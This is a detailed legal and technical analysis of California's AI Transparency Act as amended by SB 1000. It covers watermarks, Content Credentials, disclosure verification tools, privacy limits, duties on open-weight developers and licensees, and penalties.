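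Reading an identifier is also harder than detecting a watermark. In tests by Gowal and colleagues, the decoder read 99.6% of SynthID-O's payload bits correctly when alterations had random strengths, but 89.5% under the most severe combinations. The payload has more than 100 bits, so in the severe case more than ten would be wrong on average. Engineers can add some redundancy to correct errors, but in some damaged files a tool will be able to find the watermark but not identify the picture's record.

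### Deliberate removal and forgery

Those survival rates are for ordinary handling, not deliberate removal. Watermarks are harder to remove than Content Credentials, but Young and colleagues cite research in which image and audio watermarks were almost entirely removed with little loss of quality. They also cite evidence that editing a picture with an AI model can break a strong watermark, which could happen even when the person editing isn't trying to hide anything. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

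The signed record is much stronger against forgery because it depends on a secret key. The practical danger is that someone steals a certificate or obtains one under a misleading name, so C2PA has to keep its trust list up to date.

Forging a watermark is difficult but possible. If somebody transferred one from an AI-made picture to a real photograph, a detector would find the watermark and wrongly connect the photograph with an AI system. A watermark that carries an identifier gives some protection, because the tool can fetch the stored record and compare the photograph with a small copy or fingerprint of the AI-made picture. A watermark that only signals a company's involvement doesn't allow this comparison.

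### What platforms keep and show

Most people see pictures on social networks, after the platform has processed them. Young and colleagues report that some social media sites remove metadata when users upload files, and that platforms have taken "vastly different approaches" to displaying the Content Credentials they read. Support for the standard is growing. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026).

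The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) covers public-facing social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than two million unique monthly users. From January 1, 2027, these platforms must detect provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. They must show users whether such data is available, whether there is a digital signature and, where applicable, the name of the AI system or capture device. Users must also be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading a copy of the file with the data attached.

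Platforms will also be barred from knowingly stripping such data or signatures, as far as technically feasible. But platforms routinely resize and compress uploads, which breaks the hash, so even a preserved record would come back as invalid. To avoid this, a platform could keep the original file for users to download. It could also sign a new record that describes its changes and contains the old record. C2PA's specification allows for this, and Young and colleagues encourage platforms to explore it, but AB 853 does not explicitly require it.

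Platforms also have a narrower duty than providers for edited content, because they only have to disclose data showing that an AI system "substantially altered" it. OpenAI has to mark a photograph in which ChatGPT blurred a licence plate, but a platform could reasonably argue that the alteration was not substantial and did not need to appear in its main display.

AB 853 probably won't help much with watermarks. It requires platforms to look for data in a standard format, and a company's private watermark is hard to describe that way. If a screenshot has lost its Content Credentials and kept only its SynthID watermark, a platform may have no duty to check for the watermark.

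Ordinary photo metadata also follows widely adopted standards, even though anyone can edit it. Young and colleagues worry that platforms will present manipulated dates and places as provenance. The law gives platforms some room to avoid this, because the display duty covers only data that "reliably indicates" AI or camera origin. However, the separate duty to let users inspect data covers all compliant data.

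### One picture in four versions

The flooded tunnel shows how much depends on the copy that somebody uploads.

Verification is easiest when a user downloads the picture from ChatGPT and uploads the same file to OpenAI's checker. The signature traces back to the trust list, the hash matches, and the watermark is present. The tool can show who signed the record and when, and that the system created the picture. The user may conclude that this exact picture came from OpenAI's system.

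Now a website crops the picture to half its size and saves it as a new JPEG. If the website's software kept the old record, the check comes back invalid, and if it dropped the record, there is nothing to check. The watermark has probably survived, though Meta's experience leaves some doubt after such a large crop. If the tool finds the watermark, the user can conclude that at least part of the picture very likely passed through an AI system that uses it. The result would not show what the website cut away, or whether somebody later pasted a real person into the invented scene. A stored record could supply the date and system, but the tool should explain that the record describes an earlier version of the file.

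A reader then takes a phone screenshot of a post, with the picture filling a small part of the screen, and a messaging app compresses the screenshot. The Content Credentials are lost, and the watermark may be too, though it would probably have survived in a sharp, full-screen screenshot. If the tool finds nothing, the user cannot conclude anything about the scene, even though AI invented all of it.

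The fourth picture is a genuine photograph of a flooded tunnel. Somebody uploads it to ChatGPT, asks for a trivial edit and shares the result. Every mark in the file is authentic, and the tool can correctly report that OpenAI's system altered the photograph. The user's conclusion depends largely on how the tool displays this. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit occurred and, if possible, a small copy of the original, so the user can see that only a corner of the wall has changed. If the tool reports just a watermark, the user may decide that the flood never happened. Innocently sharing a screenshot of the edited photograph can cause the same misunderstanding, since the watermark may survive without the record of the edit.

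If the photographer's camera had signed the picture, the edited file's record could include the camera's record, and a checker could show that the picture began as a photograph.

### What "no disclosure found" means

A missing mark is weak evidence that AI did not make a file. Its strength depends on what people upload and how well the marks survive.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, 100 come from the provider's system, 400 from other AI systems that do not use its marks, and 500 from no AI at all. If the tool finds the marks in 98 of the provider's pictures and has no false positives, it reports "no disclosure found" for the other 902. AI made 402 of those, or about 45%, compared with 50% of the full set. A user who gets this result has therefore learned very little about whether AI made the picture.

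The same answer is much more useful for the Act's narrower question of whether the provider's system made the picture. Only 2 of the 902 unmarked pictures came from that system, so the chance that it made a given one falls from 10% to about 0.2%. That low figure depends on the marks surviving. If the tool found only 55 of the provider's 100 pictures, as with Meta's cropped images, the chance would be nearly 5%, and 47% of the unmarked pictures would be AI-made.

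The tool usually cannot distinguish these situations, because a file looks the same whether compression destroyed its watermark or it never had one. A careful provider would therefore report only that the tool found no disclosure and that sharing a file can remove marks.

Young and colleagues also expect that as Content Credentials become common, some viewers will grow suspicious of any file without them. That would be unfair to a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone. Most genuine photographs and videos have no signed record, and a missing record doesn't prove that a file is either fake or authentic.

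### Do these marks meet the Act's standard?

According to the text on CalMatters, SB 1000 requires a latent disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as technically feasible. The 2024 law covered only removal.

Content Credentials alone resist tampering well but resist removal poorly. The more natural reading of the "or" is that a mark must be hard both to tamper with and to remove, just as a lock that is "difficult to pick or break" should resist both. A provider might argue that the "or" lets it choose one, but that reading is strained.

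The provider's better argument is that adding a watermark is not feasible, but this is not very convincing for ordinary photographs and pictures. Several companies already add watermarks, and the code for WAM, VideoSeal and InvisMark is public. A provider that used only metadata would have to explain why it could not add any of these watermarks. The argument is stronger for black-and-white documents, for which good watermarks may not exist, and for new types of media that watermarking research has not yet covered.

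No watermark literally meets the standard either. Young and colleagues, writing before SB 1000, cite the demand for permanent or nearly unremovable marks as an example of technically infeasible legislation, and they are right that a skilled attacker can remove today's watermarks. But the feasibility clause means that California does not require the impossible, and the Legislature's findings describe a more modest aim, information "resilient to common transformations". SynthID-O appears to meet that aim for photographs. A court that read the standard in light of the findings would probably ask whether a provider's mark was about as durable as the best available. It would then have to decide whether a small company could be expected to match a watermark that Google offers only through partnerships.

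A private watermark less easily meets another criterion, that the disclosure be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". SynthID is widely used, but that doesn't make it a standard, and only tools with access to Google's technology can read it. It is doubtful that using SynthID alone would comply.

Linking the watermark to Content Credentials strengthens the case considerably. C2PA's specification accepts watermarks as soft bindings and refers to a list of supported algorithms. A watermark on that list, with an identifier that leads to a stored record, could fairly be called interoperable with C2PA's standard even if its detection method remained private. The identifier would also help convey the required details. A payload of about 100 bits has little room for a company name, system version, date and time, but the Act lets a provider convey these through a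 link to a permanent website. It is unclear whether an identifier that only the provider's tool can look up counts as such a link.

The linked design also deals with a problem in the Act's wording, which calls for "a latent disclosure" that meets all of the criteria. If each mark had to meet them alone, Content Credentials would fail on durability and a private watermark would probably fail on interoperability, so a provider that used both might still have no compliant mark. It is more sensible to treat a signed record and the watermark that leads back to it as one disclosure in two parts. The case for doing so is weaker if a provider embeds both without linking them, because the watermark can't be used to find the rest of the required information once the metadata is gone.

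## What may the tool reveal, record and refuse?

SB 1000 lets the tool display a person's name if that person agrees, which the 2024 law did not. It restricts more ways of handling personal information but drops the separate limit on keeping uploaded files. It also gives providers a new reason to limit access to the tool but makes it harder for them to require a login.

### Two sets of privacy rules

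| Subject | 2024 law | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool must withhold | Personal provenance data | Personal information, unless the person concerned consents after a notice |
| Information about the tool's users | No collection or retention, except contact details of people who leave feedback and agree to a reply | No collection, use, retention, sale or sharing beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act, except to communicate with people who opt in |
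| Personal information in uploads | No retention of personal provenance data | The same "strictly necessary" limit |
| The uploaded file itself | No retention for longer than necessary | No separate limit |
| Access in return for personal information | No provision | Prohibited beyond what is strictly necessary |
| Grounds for limiting access | Demonstrable risks to the AI system's security or integrity | The same, plus preventing malicious misuse of the tool |

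Morrison Foerster describes the new data rules as broader, which is mostly right, since they also cover using, selling and sharing information. But they allow collection that is "strictly necessary", whereas the 2024 law banned almost all collection of users' information. The first two drafts on CalMatters would have allowed more, because they permitted whatever was "reasonably necessary for user authentication", but the June draft removed those words.

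The Act takes its definition of personal information from California's general consumer privacy law, which includes any information that someone could reasonably link to a particular person or household. A camera's serial number therefore probably still counts, although SB 1000 deleted the 2024 law's specific reference to unique device information.

The new output ban also covers any personal information the tool detects in the content, not just provenance data. Young and colleagues recommended a useful feature that shows users a small copy of the picture as it was before an AI edit. Displaying that copy might break the ban if it shows a recognisable bystander whom the photographer later removed.

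Every mark must also carry a unique identifier, which the provider may be able to link to the account that made the file. If that link makes the identifier personal information, the tool must withhold it even though the mark must contain it. OpenAI's API avoids this conflict by returning the issuer, model and generation time where available, but not the identifier.

### A photographer who wants credit

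Suppose a photographer uses an AI system to remove a cable from a picture and wants her name in the picture's Content Credentials. Staff of the Senate privacy committee gave attribution as an example of why someone might use the new consent exception.

Before adding her name, the provider must give her a notice of which personal information the tool may display. The notice must also warn her that once she exports the picture, the information becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" and nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

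She must then expressly consent, in plain language, to including the information she specified. If she enters only her name, her consent doesn't cover the email address on her account. Accepting the provider's general terms of service would almost certainly not be enough.

The provider's software writes her name into the record, notes that the system altered the picture, and signs the whole record. When a newspaper uploads the file, the tool can display her name, the system's name and the date. It should label her name as user-supplied, because the signature doesn't show that she took the picture.

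If someone else typed her name, the "user to whom the personal information pertains" never consented, and the tool is not allowed to display it. The provider could prevent this by checking users' identities, but it would then have to collect more personal information to protect one name.

The exception is harder to apply if her own editing software added her name before she uploaded the picture. The provider's tool may find the name in the older record but no sign that she received the required notice. The cautious choice is to withhold her name, even though she wanted the credit.

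The same problem arises if she signed the older record herself. AB 853 excluded information in a digital signature from "personal provenance data", so a tool could display an individual signer's name. SB 1000 deleted both the term and the exclusion. A tool may now have to hide the name of a photographer who signed her own work, unless it can establish that she consented. This seems a poor result for a law about provenance, and may well be a drafting accident.

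Any software that reads Content Credentials can display a name that the provider's tool hides, so the photographer gains little if she later changes her mind and the provider stops showing her name.

The Act doesn't require providers to offer this kind of credit. OpenAI says that its signals contain no details about the user, organisation or prompt, so the photographer couldn't currently get her name into the record through ChatGPT alone.

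### What protects an upload with no personal information?

A designer might upload an unreleased product drawing to find out whether a supplier made it with AI. If neither the drawing nor its metadata identifies anyone, SB 1000's data limits don't apply. The 2024 law required the provider to delete the drawing once it was no longer needed for compliance. The tool section now doesn't stop the provider from keeping the drawing or training a model on it. The first draft of SB 1000 removed the deletion requirement, and no later version restored it.

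Copyright and the provider's own promises still give the designer some protection. OpenAI promises not to store files submitted for checking unless the law requires it, and not to train models on them. Google has said that its detection API does not store the images it processes, according to InfoQ (2026). A company could face legal trouble for breaking such a promise, but it can also rewrite its terms.

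In practice, the limit on personal information will protect many other uploads. Photographs often show recognisable people, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a photo's metadata may include its precise location. A provider would have to check every file for personal information to know which ones it could keep, so deleting everything is simpler. But a company short of training data might decide that the sorting was worth the effort.

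Users are best protected when they never have to send the file. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which covers the company's own AI model, runs in the user's browser, and the file never leaves the device. This works because the page reads only Content Credentials, whose signatures can be checked without a secret. A private watermark would be harder to check this way, because the company would have to put its detector on the computer of anyone who asked, including people who wanted to defeat it.

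### Why providers limit access to a detector

Anyone who can query a watermark detector without limit can learn about its weaknesses. Watermark security researchers generally treat this access as an advantage for attackers, and the advantage grows with the number of queries and the detail in each answer. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google held back a public API for its detector partly for this reason.

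But a closed detector can't help someone who has just received an alarming picture, and outsiders can't test how well it works. Indicator notes that journalists, investigators and researchers are particularly interested in these tools. Reuters needed access to Meta's detector to find that it missed heavily cropped pictures. Public access therefore exposes weaknesses to people who want them fixed as well as to people who want to exploit them.

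The 2024 law let providers limit access to the detector only if there was a demonstrable risk to the AI system itself. That did not clearly cover people who use a detector to learn how to remove watermarks, because they undermine the marks while the system that generates the pictures keeps working normally. To limit access for this reason, a provider would have had to argue that the marks were part of the system.

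SB 1000 adds a second ground, preventing "misuse of the tool for malicious purposes", which clearly covers this case. "Demonstrable" doesn't apply to the new ground, so a provider probably doesn't need evidence of a particular threat. But the limitation must still be reasonable, and the purpose it guards against must be malicious. A researcher who runs thousands of files through a tool to measure its error rate has no malicious purpose.

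Neither ground includes cost, so a provider can't rely on either to cap free checks merely to save computing power. It also can't easily justify strict limits on checking Content Credentials, because unlimited checks of a public standard reveal very little that an attacker couldn't learn elsewhere.

### Which limits are compatible with the Act?

A limit on the number of checks is the easiest measure to defend, provided it isn't too low. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says Gemini app users get about 10 image checks, 10 video checks and 10 audio checks in any 24 hours. That is enough for most people, who occasionally have a picture to check. But at that rate, one person would need 25 days to check 243 images, the number of tests Indicator ran in August. Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* reports reaching Meta's daily limit after a handful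 of uploads.

A low limit causes the most difficulty for the API the Act requires, because a newspaper that could check only a few pictures a day would get little use from it. OpenAI describes its API limits as strict. Newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits, which is a sensible compromise if the ordinary limit is high enough to be useful by itself.

To enforce a limit per person, a provider must recognise returning users, perhaps by their IP addresses, which are usually personal information. The Act permits limits but doesn't require them, so a strict reader could object that this information isn't "strictly necessary to comply". The provider's best answer is that the Act requires marks to be extraordinarily difficult to remove, and an unprotected detector would make removal easier. That seems to justify keeping a list of addresses for a day, but not a permanent history of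 what each person checked.

Mandatory logins are harder to justify. Google requires users to sign in to both Gemini and its separate detector portal. Opening an account usually requires personal information, and SB 1000 forbids providers from making access conditional on more of it than is strictly necessary. The drafters also removed the reference to user authentication, which would have given Google its best argument. Google could reply that it needs accounts to stop people from evading the daily limit, but it would have to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work.

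But the ban on conditional access can't mean everything it appears to. It covers the AI system as well as the tool, so read literally, it would stop OpenAI from requiring an email address for a ChatGPT account or card details for a subscription, since neither is necessary to comply with the AI Transparency Act. The Legislature is unlikely to have meant this in a bill that staff described as a cleanup.

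The March draft suggests a narrower purpose. Its version of the clause limited required personal information to what was strictly necessary for the consent exception, so the drafters may have worried mainly that providers would force people to put their names in their files. If a court adopted that reading, providers could more safely require ordinary logins. Until then, a cautious provider could offer a modest number of checks without an account and more to people who sign in.

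API keys raise a similar question. OpenAI's API requires a key, which identifies the customer making a request. A court would probably accept this requirement, because a provider can hardly run a secure API without some form of key. But it might object if the provider asked for much more information at registration than it needed to issue the key.

Coarse answers fit the Act best. OpenAI's API reports a watermark as "detected" or "not_detected", without a score. This gives attackers less to learn from, keeps the tool open to everyone and requires no personal information, but honest users can't tell a strong result from a borderline one. A provider can't withhold system provenance data whenever it cites security, because the Act requires the tool to output what it detects. OpenAI's approach is reasonable because it returns more detail from signed records, where secrecy matters little, than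 from watermarks.

Vetted access, in which the provider approves each user, can supplement a public tool but can hardly replace one. In May 2026, before the tool duty began, InfoQ reported that organisations could register with Google for early access to its detection API. An API open only to approved partners would now be hard to reconcile with the Act, which uses the words "a user". To justify that limit, a provider would have to show that no milder restriction could prevent the misuse it feared.

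OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their text detectors to approved or eligible organisations. California's Act allows this because its tool duty doesn't cover text. The two companies' choice suggests that at least some providers would prefer to vet who uses their other detectors too, if the law allowed it.

### TechNet's objection to the data limits

TechNet told the Assembly committee in June that the bill restricted "limited operational data needed to maintain and improve disclosure tools" and relied too heavily on user feedback. The Legislature did not change the data limits in response.

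The group has a point about feedback, because a person who uploads a picture of unknown origin usually can't tell whether the tool's answer is wrong, so many errors will go unreported. If a tool wrongly flags a genuine photograph of a politician, engineers would want to examine that exact file. Voice recordings pose a harder problem because a voice can identify the speaker even when nobody mentions a name.

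But the limits cover only personal information. A provider can count how often its tool finds a watermark, record which file formats cause crashes, and keep pictures that identify nobody. It can also test the tool on its own output and on photographs it has permission to use. It might argue that keeping a failed file for a few days is strictly necessary to run a working tool, though this argument is less convincing if it keeps the file to make general improvements, which the Act doesn't require.

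The case for strict limits rests on who uses these tools and what they upload. A teenager may want to check a fake nude image of herself. A reporter may upload a picture from a confidential source, and a record of the newspaper's checks could reveal what it is investigating. The people shown in a picture may not know that somebody has uploaded it. AI companies also want images and recordings for training, so without limits they could use a public service to collect them.

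These concerns justify the general rule, but the Legislature could have met part of TechNet's objection with another consent exception. SB 1000 lets people agree to be contacted, but it has no clause that lets them donate a misread file containing their personal information. If the tool marks a photographer's genuine self-portrait as AI-made, the photographer might let the provider keep it to fix the error. As the Act stands, the provider would have to argue that keeping the portrait was strictly necessary.

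## Who must offer a tool now, and how is the duty enforced?

Since September 30, 2026, almost anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California has had to offer a disclosure verification tool. The final text on CalMatters defines a covered provider as a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" such a system. It sets no minimum number of users, so a student who puts a homemade image generator on a free website has the same basic duties as Google.

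### The end of the one-million-user threshold

The Senate privacy committee's staff explained that removing the threshold would extend the disclosure duties to people who download and modify open-source systems, whose developers publish the code, the model's weights (its learned parameters), or both. Under the 2024 law, someone could take a published model, remove its marks and offer it on a small website without becoming a covered provider.

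This was a real gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) says open-source models have made fake nude images cheaper and easier to produce, and cites a count of over 200 million visits to "nudification" sites in the first half of 2024. That total could include many sites with fewer than a million monthly users each. Prosecutors also no longer have to prove how many people use a system, a number Indicator could only estimate from web traffic.

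The new definition still leaves out private use. Someone who modifies a model and runs it only on a home computer has not made it publicly accessible, so they have no duty to mark fake flood pictures they make with it. Posting the modified model for others to download probably creates a duty.

An app built on another company's model is a harder case. If a start-up's app sends users' requests to OpenAI's model, OpenAI produced the system that makes the pictures, and the start-up seems to have produced only an app. If the start-up instead trains a published model further and releases the result, it has a much weaker argument that someone else is the provider.

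The definition also includes systems that write only text. Under a literal reading, the maker of a small text chatbot must offer a tool for checking images, video and audio, even though the chatbot cannot produce any of them. A court would probably refuse to penalise anyone for not offering such a pointless tool, but the Act has no explicit exception for text-only systems.

### Can a small provider use somebody else's tool?

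SB 1000 lets a provider direct users to a third party's tool instead of building one. That tool must comply with the tool section, be compatible with the provider's latent disclosures, and be "clearly and conspicuously accessible" through the interface of the provider's AI system. A link only in the terms of service would not be enough. The Act doesn't require a provider to link to its own tool in this way.

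Google's detector portal is the best-known shared tool, but it does not appear to qualify as it stands. Its results don't show whose model made a file, it has no API, and users must sign in. Nvidia or Kakao would therefore take a risk by relying on it alone.

A general program for reading Content Credentials is a better candidate, because it can read any provider's signed records and display the name of the system. It would still have to meet the tool section's other requirements, including the limit on displaying personal information, which an ordinary Content Credentials program may not apply. If the provider also relies on a watermark, the tool should read that too.

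At the August news conference that the Piedmont Exedra covered, David Evan Harris of CITED predicted that the law could help new technology companies offer verification tools.

The covered provider would still bear most of the legal risk because the tool duty belongs to it. If the outside company closed its API or started charging users, the provider would have to find another tool. If many small providers relied on the same service and it shut down, they could all fall out of compliance on the same day.

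### What would compliance cost?

Becker justified removing the threshold partly by the "low implementation cost" of provenance standards compared with the cost of developing a model. He gave no figure. The costs depend on what the provider's system makes and where it runs:

| Task | What is available free | What the provider still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Signing files | C2PA's open standard and software libraries | A certificate, secure storage for the private key, and engineering time |
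| Watermarking | Public code for methods such as WAM and VideoSeal | Computing for each file, testing, and a working detector |
| Hosting the tool | Software that reads Content Credentials | A website, an API, security, and a way to handle feedback |

Signing is probably the cheapest part for a system that runs on the provider's own server. A provider could make its own certificate for free, and the Act doesn't explicitly require one from C2PA's trust list. However, software that checks the signature would then report it as valid but untrusted.

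Hosting costs vary more. A page that reads signed records in the user's browser costs very little to run, because the processing happens on the user's computer. A watermark detector usually needs a server, which can be expensive for video. If people uploaded a hypothetical 1,000 videos a day at 100 megabytes each, the server would receive about 3 terabytes a month, and the provider couldn't charge users for any of it.

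Becker's comparison is persuasive for a company that trains its own model, but much less so for someone who downloads a free model, adjusts it over a weekend and shares the result. Building and maintaining a compliant tool could easily take that person more work than making the system did. Yet the Senate committee particularly wanted the change to reach these people. The third-party option could solve most of the problem, but only once a suitable shared tool exists.

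### Models that anyone can download and change

When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's servers add the marks before the user receives the file, so the user never controls the software that adds them. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the user controls every step.

If the marking step comes after the model generates the picture, the user can skip it. The script released in 2022 with the first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion added its watermark this way. A user could turn the watermark off by deleting a few lines of code and still get the same picture.

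Signing is even harder to build into a downloaded model. The software would need a private key to sign each file, and anyone who found the developer's key in the download could sign other files in the developer's name. The developer could instead keep the key on its own server and sign files there, but users could refuse to send them.

Developers can instead train a watermark into the model's weights. Stable Signature, a method that researchers at Meta and the French research institute Inria published in 2023, does this for generators that first build a compressed internal version of a picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The method retrains the decoder to include a fixed pattern of bits in every picture, so there is no separate marking step to delete.

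But a user with the weights can replace the decoder or train it further. The Stable Signature paper found that training the watermark out began to damage the pictures. In 2024, another research group reported removing it while preserving the pictures' quality. A trained-in watermark is therefore harder to remove than one added by a line of code, but a skilled user can still remove it and may then share the unmarked model with people who lack that skill.

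A fixed pattern also can't convey everything the Act requires. It could identify the model and perhaps lead to a web page with the provider's name, but it couldn't supply the date or a unique identifier because it would be the same in every picture. The developer would have to rely on the clause that limits the marking duty to what is technically feasible.

That clause probably excuses a developer from guaranteeing marks in every picture that users make on their own computers. It's less likely to excuse a developer who adds no marks at all, since most image models can feasibly include a watermark by default. The tool duty has no feasibility limit, but a tool that reads the default marks could satisfy the narrow reading. The broad reading would require a classifier, because the developer has no record of what users make on their own computers.

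Developers who publish only weights also have difficulty directing users to an outside tool, because they can do so only through "the user interface" of their AI system, and a file of weights has none. A prominent link on the download page would serve the same purpose, but it doesn't fit that wording well.

AB 853 will bar websites that host models for download from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives the start date as January 1, 2027. This ban may be more effective than the duties on individual modifiers, because one large site is easier to find and sue than thousands of hobbyists.

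### When a licensee removes the marks

The 2024 law relied on contracts to bind licensees. As Morgan Lewis explained in August, a provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add latent disclosures. If the provider learned that a licensee had disabled them, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

This was difficult for developers of open-weight models, who often don't know who has downloaded their models and may have used open licences that cannot simply be revoked. The copyright grant in the widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for example, is irrevocable by its terms. Early drafts of SB 1000 would have made compliance harder by shortening the deadline to 48 hours. The June draft set it at 72 hours and limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees, and the August amendments added an alternative to ending the licence.

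Suppose a provider licenses an image model to a start-up. It must notify the start-up of its obligations under the Act when it grants the licence. At 9 a.m. on a Monday some months later, the provider discovers that the start-up has modified the model so that it no longer adds marks. The provider has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to choose between two responses:

- It can terminate the start-up's authorisation to use the model.
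- It can notify the start-up that the model doesn't comply, and that the provider must report it to the Attorney General if the start-up doesn't put things right.

If the provider sends the notice at the last moment, the start-up has 96 hours, until 9 a.m. the following Monday, to restore compliance or to stop using the model and stop making it available. It must also tell the provider which it did. If it doesn't reply, or replies that it did neither, the provider must report the start-up to the Attorney General. The whole process can take a week, plus the time the provider takes to report, for which the Act sets no deadline.

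The process begins only when the provider "knows" of the change, and the provider doesn't have to monitor licensees or investigate suspicions. This is reasonable for a developer whose model has been downloaded a million times, since checking every user would be impossible and intrusive. But it also gives a provider little reason to look, and an anonymous user who removes the marks usually won't receive a notice.

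The new process doesn't replace the duties of people who modify models. If the start-up offers its altered model to the public, it has probably "otherwise produced" a system and become a covered provider. It then needs its own marks and tool. It couldn't safely rely on the original developer's tool if that tool would attribute the start-up's pictures to the developer.

SB 1000 also changes the penalties for licensees. According to TechInformed, government lawyers could previously seek a court order and legal fees when a licensee kept using a system after losing its licence. The bill makes any "violator" of the Act liable for a civil penalty. This partly addresses a complaint by TechNet, which had said that the June draft left model developers to police their customers and had asked for direct duties on licensees.

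### TechNet's request for a business exemption

TechNet also asked for a clear exemption for business-to-business uses. It argued that a provider could otherwise be liable for content that customers generated without the provider's knowledge or control. The Legislature did not add the exemption.

The argument is weak as applied to the marks, because the Act doesn't make a provider responsible for what a picture shows. A provider that automatically marks every file can comply without knowing whether a customer has made an advertisement or a fake picture of a flood. The argument is stronger when a customer can disable the marks, but the licensee process already protects a provider that doesn't know the customer has done so.

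A broad exemption would also have left a large gap in the Act's coverage. Many people use AI models through apps built by a provider's business customers, and a picture made in one of those apps can reach the public as easily as one made in ChatGPT. A system that a provider supplies only to a few firms for internal work may already fall outside the Act because the public can't use it. TechNet could fairly have asked for clearer wording about such systems.

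### Video games and assistive technology

The Act exempts products that provide "exclusively non-user-generated videogames". The 2024 exemption also covered television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences", a category CITED had criticised as vague. An early draft of SB 1000 would have limited the exemption to games that couldn't produce highly realistic images, but the June draft restored the original wording after talks with the industry. The final version keeps the exemption for games but drops the other categories, which Morrison Foerster describes as narrowing the media exemption.

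A game whose studio made all of its AI scenery is therefore exempt, but one that lets players generate and share their own pictures probably isn't, because it includes user-generated material.

Systems "designed to primarily function as assistive technology" are exempt from the whole Act until January 1, 2029. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, had proposed exempting audio-based assistive technology. Some people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech, and the group argued that marking these voices could make a person's own words look synthetic and reveal that the speaker has a disability.

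According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Becker worried that bad actors would use an outright exemption to avoid the disclosure rules. He first proposed that the mark specify whether a system was designed mainly as assistive technology. The committee suggested delaying this requirement, and the final bill postpones it until 2029. The temporary exemption applies until then.

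The 2029 rule addresses only half of the group's argument. A mark that identifies an assistive voice could stop a listener from dismissing the speaker's words as fake, but it could also reveal the speaker's disability to anyone who checks the recording. Even before 2029, the exemption doesn't cover someone with ALS who speaks through a general-purpose voice generator, because it depends on what the system was designed for.

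To discourage abuse of the exemption, the Act penalizes a provider $50,000 per violation for falsely representing its system as assistive technology. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a false claim that stays up for 10 days could cost $500,000. The section that sets this penalty expires on January 1, 2029. The ban on false claims will remain, but the Act's ordinary penalty section expressly excludes it, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the separate rule that the mark itself must convey whether the system is assistive.

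### What a violation costs

The ordinary penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a covered provider is in violation counts as a separate violation. A provider that offers no tool therefore owes $150,000 after 30 days and $1,825,000 after a year. A provider that loses the case must also pay the public lawyers' reasonable costs and fees.

These sums would ruin many small providers but have little effect on the largest. The Act doesn't adjust the penalty for a company's size or give a new provider time to correct its mistakes, although it gives licensees 96 hours. The statute sets the penalty at exactly $5,000, not "up to" $5,000 as the Piedmont Exedra describes it. Prosecutors can still choose not to sue, and most would presumably not spend time on a student whose website has few visitors.

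It is less clear how to count other violations. A provider that offers no tool and adds no marks for 30 days might owe $150,000 for each failure, or $300,000 in total. A prosecutor might try to count every unmarked picture as a separate violation, but the daily rule suggests that a day's output is one violation.

The daily rule lists covered providers, large online platforms and makers of capture devices, but not licensees. A licensee that ignored a notice for a month might therefore owe $5,000 only once, unless it had also become a covered provider by offering its modified system to the public.

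Only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for these penalties. The Piedmont Exedra reported that district attorneys can bring cases, but the statute doesn't list them. A person harmed by an unmarked deepfake would have to persuade one of these officials to act or find another law to sue under.

SB 1000 also ends some suits that officials might have filed in the Act's first two months. A suit filed before September 30 cannot continue if the conduct it challenges no longer violates the Act. For example, if a city attorney had sued a company in September for not offering visible labels, the suit would have to end because SB 1000 removed that duty.

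A suit filed in September over a missing tool could probably continue because a company with no tool would have broken both versions of the law, even though the tool's name has changed. A large provider that went without one from August 2 to the end of November could owe $605,000 for those 121 days. A provider with fewer than a million users would owe nothing for the days before September 30, since the duty didn't yet apply to it.

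The clause doesn't mention suits filed after September 30 over earlier conduct that is now lawful. A court would probably reject those too, since it would be strange to end suits filed earlier but allow later ones.

### Has anyone enforced or challenged the Act?

No suit under the Act had been widely reported by early December 2026. SB 1000 requires the Attorney General to set up a way for providers to report licensees but sets no deadline, and no such reporting system had been prominently announced. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected only "potential minor costs" for the state Department of Justice, which suggests that legislators did not foresee a large enforcement programme.

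Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against AI companies on grounds other than marks and checking tools. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release about OpenAI, says his department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. He sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the case as about developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

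On the day he signed SB 1000, Governor Newsom also approved a separate measure that he describes as prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark. This could matter for open-weight models, because the AI Transparency Act puts its duties mainly on companies and has no general ban on ordinary users removing marks from files.

The federal government is a more serious threat to state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the federal campaign against these laws to an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that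 federal law overrides conflicting state rules such as Colorado's AI Act.

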